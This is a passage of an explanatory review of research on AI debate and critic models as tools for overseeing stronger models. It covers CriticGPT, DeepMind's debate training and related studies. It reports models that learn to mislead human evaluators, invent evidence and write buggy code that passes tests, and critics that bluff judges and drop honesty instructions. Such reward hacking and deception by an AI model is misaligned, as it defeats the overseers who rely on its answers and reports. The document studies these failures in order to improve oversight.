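| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means that its wrong answers had become more convincing. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the reward based on judgments of arguments. Their errors rose by 15.6 points, while approval rose by only 6.0. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, then for every 100 answers they judged, they accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones.

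The trained models cherry-picked or made up supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

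The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. Nobody argued against the model, though a critic might have pointed out the invented evidence. The experiment therefore shows how training for approval can corrupt a setup close to consultancy.

### Critics that help people find flaws

OpenAI had already tested such critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries, some with a flaw the writer had deliberately hidden. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they could read critiques from a language model. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unaided objections valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the critiques did not noticeably lower the quality of the objections.

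Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved even faster. Debate needs refutation to keep pace with persuasion. However, these critics had learned by imitating human critiques, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that models could detect flaws they did not put into words, and that this gap did not clearly narrow as models grew.

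McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of them. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

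CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, reporting problems that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors who worked without it.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who had the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second reviewer did so only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed a false objection.

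The planted bugs made it hard for CriticGPT to earn good ratings through persuasion alone, because the contractors who rated its critiques knew where the bug was. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. People supervising a system that knows more than they do can still plant errors, but only errors they understand. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code, which is the goal of training the critic.

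### Rewarding the winner of a debate

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can easily provide, so the experiments below use AI judges instead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear success. An AI judge answered questions about a story more accurately after the debaters trained to win against each other. Anthropic's attempt the year before produced no significant improvement.

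In that experiment, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer, and asked whether training on debate made those answers more accurate. They published the results in August 2026 as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI system provides the feedback, and reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is given.)

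A generator writes a solution to a hard competition-style maths problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. One model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both generator and critic. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about two thirds of the problems itself and does not change during training. It votes eight times on each solution, and each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if the generator gets six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that rewarded the generator for matching them.

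| What determined the reward | Generator's peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw only the solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also saw a critique | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and came from four runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

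They consider it more important that accuracy held. Without a critic, the generator kept earning more reward while its answers got worse. It learned to write passages aimed at swaying the judge instead of solving the problem, and the judge's reviews became shorter and more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there.

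The generator may have taken longer to exploit the judge partly because it was learning everything more slowly. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers made each update four times smaller and used only half of each batch to train the generator to solve problems. Two simpler remedies failed, though. Accuracy fell faster when the generator had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, and the generator exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side.

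### Instructions, rewards and word limits

Results from debaters that were only instructed to argue may not apply to trained ones. In most of the runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack every solution, because the reward went only to attacks that worked. The reward also led generators told to give wrong answers to ignore that instruction, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

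The results depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic's long attacks won almost every time. The team adds in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the generator's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, since it can adapt its attack to a solution the generator has already committed to. They expect players trained on debate to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a word limit may stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

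Even with the limit, critics mixed real objections with quibbles and emphatic language. The team tolerates this because developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training and discard the critic. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the pressure makes the generator more accurate. This is a weaker requirement than the original claim, because the truthful side no longer has to win every time. The judge only has to reward right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, right answers are still rewarded three times as often as wrong ones.

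In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to classify solutions itself, but it was much slower to learn to convince the judge. Even when it could recognise the true verdict, it often failed to persuade the judge of it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. OpenAI's critics had a related problem in 2022, when they failed to describe some of the flaws they could detect.

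### Why one critic bluffed more than another

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The generator again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became worse at recognising correct solutions.

The DeepMind team attributes the difference between the two experiments to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model had nearly mastered their easier problems, both as generator and as critic, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. The DeepMind team thinks this also led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning. Wells and colleagues blame their debate rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection, deserved or not, and gave it the last word. Those rules probably encourage spurious objections, but they cannot explain the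 difference, because the critic in DeepMind's main version had the same incentive and also spoke last.

The judge's strength is probably part of the explanation. When Kenton and colleagues removed their judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, their critic also bluffed routinely and the judge often believed it. Giving the generator an extra turn to reply helped with the weakened judge but not with the normal one. With that turn, training under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without it.

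It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, had a weaker model judge them, and favoured those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest made the chosen answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but favouring the most effective critiques brought no detectable further gain.

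Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because choosing the best of 10 or 20 attempts puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the generator has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main tests, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

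### What the critic must know and the judge must check

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when an untrained critic helps a weaker judge. A proposer answered a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The researchers averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would not score well. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic.

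| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was present and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

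Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability may matter more than the gap between critic and judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give a simpler condition in *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post they rewrote in June 2026 after adding maths problems. They say debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability.

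These gains may shrink if training rewards the critic for winning, because the critic in this experiment was free to agree. Suppose it objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, an objection by itself raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 50% to 80%. If the critic learns to object to every answer, only the content of its objections can help the judge. A judge that still took each objection as evidence of an error would be misled about every right answer.

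### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater may believe a false answer, in which case defending it is not lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their original answers.

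The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. When both sides wrote simultaneously, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Models trained on similar text tend to have similar opinions, so the judge probably often shared the debater's beliefs. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without information about the debaters' beliefs, and rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

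The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether truth has an advantage. If belief does make a debater more persuasive, a sincerely mistaken model will be more persuasive on the wrong side. When the models could choose a side and had read that the judge probably held the opposite view, they often abandoned their own. Rewarding debaters for winning could therefore teach them to argue for whatever the judge already believes.

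### From AI judges to people

Carro and colleagues (2026) found that reading debates made people more accurate but did not help weaker AI models comparably in most settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These two models already knew most of the answers, while most people in the main experiment started out wrong, so the models had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people are better at following a debate. The debaters also had not trained to win.

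There is better evidence that exploitation carries over from automatic judges to people. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment trained on automatic stand-ins for human judgment rather than directly on the evaluators' verdicts, and what they learned still misled people. Longer arguments, which swayed DeepMind's judge, also seemed to sway human readers of the detective-story debates. A critic trained to beat an AI judge may therefore learn some tricks that work on people.

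Unlike a fixed AI judge, people can learn from experience to defend themselves against deception. For example, quiz takers gradually became harder for Claude to deceive. But when developers train against a model of human judgment, people's growing caution doesn't affect training unless the developers collect new verdicts and update the model.

In a post about their work, the DeepMind researchers say they expect current AI systems to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Those people would have to recognise when a trained critic had misled the AI judge. Researchers could test whether people can do this by showing them debates about problems with known answers, from before and after training, much as Wen and colleagues did with answers that no critic had challenged.
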